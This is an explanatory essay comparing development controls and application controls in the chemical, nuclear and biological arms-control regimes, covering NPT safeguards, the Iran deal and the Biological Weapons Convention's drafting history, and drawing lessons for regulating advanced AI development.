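# Controlling development or controlling application: what the nuclear and biological weapons regimes show for advanced AI

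## What is the difference between controlling development and controlling application?

Arms control is agreement among states to limit weapons. Some agreements ban the use of a weapon in war, others ban owning or transferring it, and a few restrict research or testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines arms control broadly enough to include all of these, as agreements "to control the research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons. Within this range, development control means rules on the research, building or testing that produces a technology, while application control means rules on possessing, transferring or using what the technology produces.

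The distinction now matters in practice because people look to the older treaties for guidance on artificial intelligence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), for instance, reviews five security arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports, for lessons that might apply to AI. The nuclear and biological regimes are often said to have controlled use and left research alone, which is roughly true, but the exceptions matter a good deal for AI.

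### The stages a weapon passes through

The atomic bomb illustrates the stages. The first was research. In late 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium struck by neutrons yields much lighter elements, and physicists soon worked out that the atom was splitting. Neither chemist was designing a weapon. Development turned the finding into a design for a device, and testing showed that the device worked. The first test, code-named Trinity, was also the first nuclear explosion, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*. The remaining stages are production in number, possession of a stockpile, transfer to another state or group, and use.

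Real programmes do not separate these stages so neatly. The United States had to produce plutonium before it could test a device at Trinity, and scientists rarely agree on where research ends and development begins. Production is also hard to classify. Building a first working device is part of development, but making the hundredth copy of a proven design is closer to possession, because the technology already exists and only the quantity a state holds changes.

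### Purpose and activity

Rules differ both in the stage at which they apply and in whether they depend on what people are trying to achieve. A purpose-based rule forbids an activity only when its aim is hostile, while an activity-based rule forbids or limits the activity whatever its aim.

A company developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow the bacterium that causes the disease, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) permits this. A military laboratory that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the convention, even though the two teams might do identical work for weeks. Only their purpose differs, and the best outward sign of purpose is whether the type and amount of material make sense for peaceful work, as a few flasks probably do and several tonnes do not.

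The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* (1963), usually known as the Partial Test Ban, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in those places. The second half of that phrase means the ban applies whatever the purpose of the explosion, so a government that used a nuclear charge to dig a harbour would break the treaty, as would one testing a warhead. One reason, given in the preamble, is that the parties wanted to end the contamination of the environment by radioactive substances. Fallout is the same whatever the explosion is for. The treaty still allowed underground explosions, as long as no radioactive debris crossed the country's border.

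A purpose-based rule lets medicine and industry continue, but someone has to judge intent, and a determined violator can claim to be developing a vaccine. An activity-based rule is usually easier to check, since inspectors only have to establish whether the activity, such as a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, took place. But it forbids harmless work along with the dangerous kind. States accept that more readily when the harmless work is worth little to them. Hardly anyone needed atmospheric nuclear explosions for civil purposes, but a ban on microbiology would be harder to accept because a great many people need it.

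The stage at which a rule applies, development or use, is independent of whether the rule depends on purpose. The protocol on blinding lasers, attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, applies at the stage of use and defines the banned weapons by their purpose. Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it bans the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on technical features such as a laser's power. They see this as a way around the familiar problem that negotiators are bad at predicting how a technology will develop.

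### Dual-use chemicals

That problem is worst with dual-use technology, which has both civil and hostile uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and it was also the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale.

The early treaties restricted what armed forces could build or how they could fight. European powers signed them in 1868, 1899, 1907, 1922, 1930 and 1936, covering exploding and expanding bullets, gas, air-delivered weapons, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre point out that none of them tried to stop the spread of the underlying science. Even the restrictions they did impose were sometimes worded too narrowly. The pre-war ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so it technically allowed German troops to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915.

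The *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), known as the Geneva Protocol, condemns the use in war of poisonous gases "and of all analogous liquids materials or devices", and extends the ban to bacteriological warfare. It covers only use. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as part of the laws of war, which left states free to acquire and stockpile the weapons; 146 states were party to it in April 2025. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that even the ban on use would cease to bind them if any one country failed to comply, so for them it was closer to a promise not to use the weapons first.

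Negotiators in 1925 saw the difficulty of going beyond a ban on use. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), an essay on the disarmament site The Trench, dates the discovery of the dual-use dilemma to those talks. A solution had to let a factory make chlorine for waterworks but detect when the same factory made it for a gas attack.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines chemical weapons partly by their intended purpose. Article I forbids states ever to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations to use them. The list does not include research. The definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a purpose the convention does not prohibit and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture,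 medicine and research, according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

This test is the general-purpose criterion, and the BWC has its own version. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* adds that a chemical meant for weapons counts as a weapon whether or not it appears on any of the convention's lists. So the ban does not go out of date when chemists invent something new. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives this as a reason the drafters chose the test. It also applies the test to chlorine, which is a chemical weapon if someone releases it as a method of warfare or in another deliberate act meant to harm or kill.

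The convention also sets limits that apply regardless of motive, so inspectors do not have to rely on judging intent alone. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* places these limits on Schedule 1, the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals. A state may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Most production must take place in a single small facility, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medical work are exempt from declaration and inspection, but laboratories working on protection against chemical weapons are not.

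The annex also requires a state to give 30 days' notice before it sends any Schedule 1 chemical to another state. Medical and diagnostic samples of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that cyanobacteria make in nature, need no advance notice if they are 5 milligrams or less. This exception was needed because the activity-based rule also covered work that nobody wanted to stop. The annex is still a useful precedent because it limits the quantity of permitted research, using numerical limits that an inspector can check.

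### Seven agreements by stage and type

According to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022), governments before 1945 regulated how armies used certain technologies in wartime. After the atomic bomb, people widely recognized for the first time that states also needed to regulate the spread of technologies in peacetime. Trager acknowledges forerunners, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which briefly limited the size of warships.

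The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, of 1968, forbids the recognised nuclear powers to hand over nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices" or to help other states make them. The other parties promise not to make or acquire any. The *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty*, of 1972, limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, and it banned the development and testing of certain kinds of defence as well as their deployment. The Comprehensive Test Ban of 1996 would extend the ban on nuclear explosions to every environment, including underground. The list of acts forbidden by the BWC comes from *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

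| Agreement | Stages it reaches | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 Geneva Protocol | Use in war | Purpose-based: use in war is hostile by definition |
| 1963 Partial Test Ban | Testing, and any other nuclear explosion, except contained ones underground | Activity-based |
| 1968 NPT | Transfer; manufacture and possession by states without the bomb | Mixed: no explosive device for any aim, other nuclear work free if peaceful |
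| 1972 BWC | Development, production, possession, transfer | Purpose-based |
| 1972 ABM Treaty (United States withdrew in 2002) | Development, testing and deployment of sea-, air-, space-based and mobile land-based systems | Activity-based |
| 1993 CWC | Development, production, possession, transfer, use | Purpose-based, with activity-based caps on the most dangerous chemicals |
| 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban (not in force) | Testing, and any other nuclear explosion, everywhere | Activity-based |

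Only the first row covers use alone. The other six apply before use, and five of them cover development or testing. So the claim that the regimes controlled use is wrong as stated. It is much more accurate to say that they left research free, since none of the seven bans research by name, although the chemical caps limit how much of a substance a researcher may make.

Bans on development also differ in whether they depend on purpose. The BWC and the CWC forbid the development of a weapon, so they do not cover a scientist who handles the same organism or molecule for a peaceful purpose. The ABM Treaty forbade the development of whole classes of missile defence regardless of a state's intentions, which were always defensive. Only the second kind of rule stops an activity that its drafters consider dangerous or destabilising even when the people doing it mean well.

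### How an AI model is made

A language model, the type of system behind chatbots, starts as a huge collection of random numbers. During the training run, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word or piece of a word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The final numbers, called weights, make up the trained model and can be copied like any other file.

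Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, or by setting it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the weights towards whatever scored well. For many of these tasks, they connect the model to software tools so that it can run commands, edit files or search the web. They test what the model can do and how it behaves, both during and after training. Next, or while testing continues, the developer deploys the model internally, which means that its own staff use it, perhaps to write code for the next model. Release is the last step, and a company may delay or skip it. The company can keep the weights private and offer access through an online service, or it can publish the weights, which it cannot then recall.

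These steps only loosely match the stages of a weapon. There is almost no production stage, because once the weights exist, a second copy costs next to nothing. Trager makes the same point about the software of autonomous weapons, which "spreads easily through copying" while the hardware does not. A bomb design does nothing by itself, but a model has to run to be trained or tested, and if it has tools, it acts on real computers while it runs. Internal deployment is even harder to place, because the developer is already using the product though nobody outside has received it.

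Writers on arms control have mostly focused on controlling application. CNAS considers a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible and sees more promise in rules on specific uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and think a regime that tried to contain it would probably fail. Both sources discuss military AI, where the main worry is how armed forces will use it, so application control is a sensible place to begin.

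Controlling only application is less obviously sensible if harm can come before anyone decides to apply the result. A model might do damage during training or a test, or a thief might copy the weights from a developer that never meant to release them. Rules on application would then take effect too late. A purpose-based rule on development would not help much either, because the developer had no hostile aim. Trager observes that AI systems can have harmful effects despite their designers' best intentions. His example is social media, where the systems were already in public use, but the same reasoning applies before release. An activity-based rule could reach such harm, but it would also restrict a great deal of harmless work, and someone would have to be able to verify compliance. Is AI development dangerous enough in itself to justify such a rule, and do the nuclear and biological regimes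 offer any precedent for one that works?

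## How does the nuclear regime restrain weapons while leaving research open?

The nuclear regime works mostly by tracking material. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised and expensive equipment. After plans in 1946 for international ownership of the nuclear industry failed, governments eventually settled for a looser arrangement, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty lets nearly every country study nuclear physics, run reactors and, on the usual reading, even enrich uranium, provided that inspectors can account for the material. This approach is poorly suited to controlling work that needs no material, such as modelling a bomb on a computer.

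### What Articles I to IV forbid and allow

The treaty divides its members into two classes. UNODA's *Text of the Treaty* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

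Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear devices "to any recipient whatsoever", including allies and private groups, and from helping other states make them. It does not limit what the five research, design or build for themselves. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but many other members complain that the five have done little to disarm.

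Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. This also rules out nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals, so Article V offered these states the benefits of peaceful explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs. They would then not need to develop the technology themselves to get those benefits.

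Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also bars all members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material.

Article IV of the treaty protects an "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in conformity with Articles I and II. It also commits all members to help one another with peaceful research through the fullest possible exchange of equipment and scientific information.

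Critics have long thought this too generous. At a 2005 hearing of the House International Relations Committee, one speaker complained that under the common reading of the treaty, a state may legally develop every technology relevant to nuclear weapons except weaponization, the step of turning the material into a working device. The speaker added that the treaty does not mention a right to enrich uranium or to reprocess used reactor fuel to separate its plutonium. That is correct, but Article IV does protect "production", a word that a state can cite to defend enriching uranium for its reactors.

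### Where "manufacture" begins

The treaty never defines "manufacture". Getting from textbook physics to a finished bomb takes calculations, experiments with conventional explosives, the shaping of metal parts and final assembly, and Article II does not specify which of these is the first illegal step.

In 1968, William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate the American view of what would breach the treaty. He said that facts showing an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a breach. His examples were building an experimental or prototype device and producing components that could only be relevant to one. He said other activities might also count, but the United States thought it impossible to write a comprehensive definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) quotes his testimony.

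On this account, manufacture begins well before a state has a working bomb. Foster's two examples, a prototype and a part useful only in a bomb, are the easy cases because an inspector who finds either one hardly needs to ask about motive. Whether earlier work counts as manufacture depends on its purpose, and it is unclear whether a state that orders bomb calculations but builds nothing has crossed the line.

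The State Department used similar reasoning in 2005, when it concluded that Iran was violating Article II. It cited the breadth and secrecy of Iran's nuclear work, its covert purchasing and the lack of a good economic reason for the programme. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts deny that a state's apparent intentions can prove a violation. The treaty also has no procedure for deciding whether a member has broken it. The department described the issues behind its finding as unresolved in 2010 and as resolved in 2016. The Congressional Research Service still considers it unclear whether Iran has violated the NPT.

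### How inspectors follow the material

Because purpose is so hard to establish, the regime's daily work focuses on uranium and plutonium. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core task as the timely detection of diversion, meaning the removal of a significant amount of material that a state could turn into weapons.

A state first declares all its nuclear material, where it is, and the design of each plant that handles it. The older rule let a state wait to report a new plant's design until 180 days before material entered the plant, while the current one requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it would go back to the older rule, and used this to defend not disclosing the underground enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009. The IAEA's lawyers replied that a state cannot change such an arrangement on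 its own.

The next step is accounting. The plant operator takes the opening stock of material, adds what arrived and subtracts what left. Inspectors compare the result with what they can measure at the plant. In March 2022 they checked material that Iran had dissolved at its uranium conversion plant and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Iran's corrected figures implied that it had under-reported the uranium at a Tehran laboratory almost twenty years earlier. Iran withdrew the corrections in October 2024, which reopened the discrepancy.

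Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot watch every site all the time, so they leave seals and cameras. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container or a valve, and a camera records whether anyone moved equipment between visits. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". After a long gap, inspectors may have to measure everything again, and some questions can no longer be answered. The Congressional Research Service cites a June 2026 report in which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran has made is lost and "cannot be restored".

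Inspectors routinely visit declared plants to check the books, take measurements and service the cameras. If the state's answers do not satisfy them, the director general can call for a special inspection, which may include places the state never declared. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of a few dozen member states, can demand access and report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

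To judge how much missing material should cause alarm, the agency uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. A 2005 Congressional Research Service report puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that enrichment concentrates.

This system works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Reducing that to one significant quantity would require an accuracy of 0.1%.

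Inspectors can reliably detect only a larger loss. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5% of years would have a 95% chance of catching a real theft only if the missing amount reached about 3.3 standard deviations. That is some 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs.

Taking stock every month would reveal a large sudden theft quickly, because each month's uncertainty is under 7 kilograms. But if a scale always reads 1% low, the monthly errors still add up to the same 80 kilograms by the end of the year, and somebody who takes a little at a time can hide the theft within them. This is a good reason to have seals and cameras as well, since a recording that shows nobody opened a vault's only door is useful evidence however poor the scales are.

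### Undeclared plants, and research on the fuel cycle

All this works at plants that the inspectors know about. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but it ran a secret weapons programme that came to light in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which uses the nuclear record as a guide to checking computing chips, judges that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Inspections had concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

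According to VCDNP (2019), a research centre in Vienna, the discovery ended a common belief that the agency only had to check the material a state chose to declare. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board of Governors confirmed that inspectors must establish whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Some lawyers dispute this. *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (2013), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, argues that Board decisions cannot settle what a safeguards agreement means. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* defends the agency's authority to look for undeclared material and activities. The agency has followed the Board's interpretation for more than three decades, so the objection has had little practical effect.

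The agency's authority was of limited use without better tools, so it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a safeguards agreement. The Board approved a model text in 1997. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), safeguards shifted from counting known quantities of material to building a full picture of a state's nuclear activities, including its imports and exports.

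Article 2 of the model protocol requires a state to describe research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, and to say where it takes place, even when the work uses no nuclear material. The fuel cycle includes enrichment, reactor operation and reprocessing. The requirement covers work that the state funds, authorises, controls or commissions. The state must also make every reasonable effort to find out about private work on enrichment or reprocessing and report it. Theoretical and basic scientific research is exempt.

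The protocol therefore requires states to report research but does not limit it. A government may develop a better centrifuge as long as it tells the IAEA. The protocol's definition of research covers only the fuel cycle, so a state has to report research on making the material for a bomb but not research on designing the bomb.

States must also report each year on the manufacture of equipment on one list, and every quarter on exports of items on a second. VCDNP points out that nobody has updated either list since 1997, although the Board can amend them without renegotiating the protocol. The exporters' own list, from which the second one derives, was in its thirteenth version by 2019. An advisory committee considered a revision in 2006 but could not agree on any recommendation, and Iran led the resistance.

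### Weapon design without nuclear material

Inspectors have less legal authority when no uranium or plutonium is involved. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency lacked "an all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". His February 2006 report to the Board described the agency's legal authority over possible weapons work as limited unless the work had some connection to nuclear material.

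Article III of the NPT partly supports both sides of this dispute. It defines the purpose of safeguards as verifying that a state is keeping its treaty obligations, which include the promise not to manufacture a bomb, but it applies the procedures to nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors may ask to visit a site without showing that it holds any nuclear material, and that member states disagree about how far this right extends. It expects the Board to support a demand for access more readily when the connection to nuclear material is close.

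Iran became the main test. The agency asked about research on high explosives and about scientific papers published in Iran on the behaviour of neutrons, the particles that sustain a chain reaction. Iran disputed the evidence and said that full answers would expose its conventional military work. The questions stayed open for years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* explains that they closed only because the 2015 nuclear deal could not take effect until Iran cooperated. In December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, with some activities afterwards, and found no credible sign of such work after 2009. *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*, from the United States Institute of Peace, adds that Iran does not seem to have disclosed everything. The agency's standing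 powers had not been enough to obtain answers, and it took a political bargain to get even limited ones.

That bargain, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also restricted research more than the NPT does. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, as a gaseous compound, and to limit the types of centrifuge it tested. It also agreed to do no research and development for 15 years on uranium or plutonium metallurgy, which is civil science in many countries but also a step towards a bomb.

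Section T of the deal's Annex I went further and named specific weapon-design activities. Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, or several kinds of specialised equipment suited to developing one. Because some of that equipment has other uses, Iran could use it for non-nuclear purposes if the Joint Commission, the committee of the deal's participants, approved and the work was open to monitoring. The computer models had no such exception. Simulating a nuclear explosive device would therefore have broken the deal even if no uranium was involved, and nobody would have had to decide whether the simulation amounted to "manufacture".

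The deal was much less clear about how anyone would check compliance with Section T. As Hibbs and Persbo (2015) pointed out in *Verification in Iran*, the IAEA was not a party to the deal but would monitor its nuclear provisions if the agency's Board agreed. In Resolution 2231, the Security Council then asked the agency to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments in general, without mentioning Section T. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor as head of the agency, said his tools for checking the section were limited because Iran had promised declarations and access under other parts of the deal but not under this one. Russia held that the agency had no authority over the section.

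Until July 2019, official reports indicated that Iran was meeting its commitments. Those reports are reasonable evidence about centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors could count and weigh, but weak evidence about computer simulations, which leave no particles for inspectors to sample.

Paragraph 27 of the resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), states that the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state or for the NPT. So the clearest nuclear ban on research-like work applied to one country, which accepted it after years of suspicion in exchange for sanctions relief.

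The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal had provided. Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, in August 2025. Once a participant complained of serious non-performance, the Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief, which any permanent member could veto. If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned, as they did on 27 September 2025. China, Russia and Iran dispute that this was valid. The Congressional Research Service regards the deal as effectively no longer in force.

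### Forecasts, failures and the state of the treaty in 2026

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that by the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. More than sixty years later there are nine: the five the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Baker counts only ten states that have not promised by treaty to do without nuclear weapons.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985, and its case is the most damaging to the treaty. Inspectors found in the early 1990s that its account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and it resisted their demands for more access. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal, which Article X allows on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2005 records that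 inspectors could verify nothing there that year, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught the discrepancy, but the treaty lets members acquire most of the skills and plants needed for a bomb and then leave.

Baker finds that the strongest form of safeguards, in which a state also accepts the Additional Protocol, has a better record, with no known major failures. This is encouraging, but the record covers only a few known attempts to cheat and would not include undiscovered violations.

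Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of nuclear material. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, partly because it had never credibly explained man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. The inspectors left for safety reasons and have not returned to the bombed nuclear facilities. Before the attacks Iran had enriched uranium to as much as 60%, compared with the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67%, and the IAEA put its stockpile at more than twenty times the permitted amount. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped nearly all remaining safeguards work in the country. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in June 2026 that he could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts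 of the enriched uranium. American and Iranian officials said in the spring that enrichment had not resumed, but the inspectors cannot confirm this.

The dispute carried over into the NPT's review process. Members meet roughly every five years to assess the treaty, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 produced no agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, citing anonymous diplomats, reports that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about their own disarmament. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) says that delegates came remarkably close to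 agreement, and that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The treaty remains in force because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) concedes that how much the treaty has limited the number of nuclear states "can be debated". Sceptics argue that the forecasts described what many countries could do, not what they intended, so falling short of them is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Most states that signed probably did not want a bomb, or had already decided against one. South Africa built a handful of weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Germany and Japan had American protection, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Of the states that really wanted a bomb, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty, North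 Korea left it, and it took a war to stop Iraq.

A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center makes the opposite case. Before the NPT, many governments were considering nuclear weapons, or at least the ability to make them. The paper argues that without verification they would have kept suspecting one another's reactors, and many would have kept a weapons option "just in case". This seems right about undecided states, which have much less reason to start a bomb programme if a neighbour's reactor is inspected. That reassurance does not stop a government that has already decided to build a bomb. The treaty probably deserves a good part of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because alliances and American pressure also influenced governments in those decades, often in the same countries.

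## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention ban development but not research?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans development but places no limit on research because negotiators worked from a Soviet draft. The Soviet Union and its allies put that draft forward in 1971, and it did not mention research. An earlier British draft, from 1969, had banned research aimed at producing biological weapons but did not mention development. Britain regretted losing its research clause but does not seem to have fought hard for it before the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. Weapons research is difficult to tell apart from work on vaccines, and the countries with defensive programmes meant to keep them.

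### Britain's research clause

Until the late 1960s, diplomats mostly dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. In August 1968 Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, which it thought would be easier to agree. The British plan, reprinted in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), would have banned research aimed at producing biological agents for hostile use or the equipment for spreading them. To check compliance, civil health authorities would have access to any research that might raise suspicion, international investigators could examine it if required, and the public could see as much as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

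Britain tabled a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Fred Mulley, the minister in charge, told Parliament that day that it would ban the production and possession of biological warfare agents as well as their use, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Each party would also promise not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned items. The draft no longer gave health authorities access to laboratories, and relied instead on investigations after a complaint.

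Even this clause depended on the purpose of the work. It covered experiments on how long bacteria survive in the air if the aim was to build a bomb, but not if the aim was to build a better filter.

SIPRI's 1971 volume on chemical and biological warfare (CBW), *The Prevention of CBW*, points out that the British draft banned research but did not mention development or testing. Britain also intended to continue its defensive research, which at the time required making some of the agents. The draft seemed to imply a limit on how much could be made but gave no figure.

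### How the clause disappeared

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. A *National Security Decision Memo* (1969) from that month made it American policy to support international efforts to limit biological programmes to "defensive research and development only". The British clause was compatible with this policy because it covered only research aimed at producing weapons. But the United States had just decided to keep a defensive programme, so it had little reason to want a strict rule on research.

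In 1970, Sweden examined the stages of weapons work to see which ones a treaty could ban. It concluded that states could forbid development and testing, but that research would have to be exempt from both the ban and compulsory verification. Yugoslavia partly disagreed, and wanted each country to ban weapons research under its own laws and put the institutions that had done such work under civilian control.

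The British draft of August 1970 still contained the research clause. The Soviet Union and its allies had insisted for years on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but on 30 March 1971 they submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. It adopted the substance of the British proposal but added development to the list of banned activities and left out research. SIPRI's history gives their reasons for also leaving out a ban on use, chiefly that the Geneva Protocol already covered it, but gives no reason for leaving out research.

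Leaving research out of the ban suited countries that intended to comply with the treaty. The Soviet Union, which went on to run a vast secret weapons programme, may also have wanted the omission to protect its laboratories, but a government prepared to break a ban on production had little need to avoid a ban on research.

The Soviet draft became the basis of the talks, and the United States and the Soviet Union then produced identical versions, which UNODA dates to 5 August 1971. In a parliamentary answer that November, the British minister Joseph Godber said that the original British draft had differed from the Soviet one mainly in banning use and including a procedure for complaints of use (Hansard, 1971). He did not mention research. Britain had worked mostly that year to get the treaty to cover use, and Godber warned that reopening the wording could put the agreement at risk. The UN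 General Assembly approved the text on 16 December by 110 votes to none with one abstention, according to the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov.

### What Article I forbids

Article I commits each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store, acquire or keep a microbe, toxin or other biological agent unless its type and quantity have a "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed for using them in war or with another hostile aim.

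The condition in the paragraph on agents is the BWC's general-purpose criterion. Its first part concerns the type of agent. A civil laboratory has almost no reason to hold, for example, a strain of anthrax altered to defeat the vaccine. But a military laboratory might say that it needs the same strain to develop a better vaccine, so the type alone rarely determines whether the convention allows a laboratory to hold an agent.

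Quantity is the next part of the test. A vaccine manufacturer can justify far more of a bacterium than a university can, but the treaty contains no figures like the chemical convention's one-tonne limit. Jozef Goldblat, who also wrote SIPRI's history of the negotiations, notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) that the parties have no agreed standard for how much each purpose requires and do not have to declare what they hold. He adds that the material accounting used in other arms control is not practicable here. One reason is that bacteria multiply. With enough nutrients, a culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours, so a correct inventory can be out of date within hours.

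The drafters argued most about the justification. Britain first required an "independent peaceful justification". The Netherlands found "independent" confusing and thought governments would interpret "peaceful" differently, so it proposed allowing only what was exclusively required for prophylactic or protective purposes. Britain dropped "independent" but rejected the narrower wording because it would have excluded legitimate civil uses. The test in the Soviet draft was whether the agents were "designed for" preventing disease or for other peaceful purposes. The final treaty uses the British word, "justification", which seems the better choice because the owner of an agent has to offer a justification and other people can compare it with the facts, whereas what the agent is designed for depends on the owner's intentions.

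According to Goldblat, the negotiators took "prophylactic" to include diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. They took "protective" to cover items such as masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but not biological agents kept for retaliation or deterrence. Nobody clarified "other peaceful purposes", though Goldblat assumes it includes scientific experiments.

Someone still has to decide whether a country's justification is good enough. Britain had imagined that investigators would report what a country was producing and how it explained this. The Security Council and the other parties would then judge the explanation. But the convention has no regular inspections, so each government mostly judges its own justification.

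### Why research is hard to separate from weapons work

Goldblat suggests that the treaty omits research partly because civil research is hard to distinguish from military research, whether defensive or offensive. To test whether a vaccine protects against an airborne attack, for example, a defence laboratory may have to expose vaccinated animals to the airborne agent. The results are also useful to someone planning such an attack.

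He also finds it hard to draw a line between research and development in biology. A nuclear programme eventually needs large and distinctive plants, but a country can go from researching a biological agent to developing it in the same ordinary research facility, with similar equipment.

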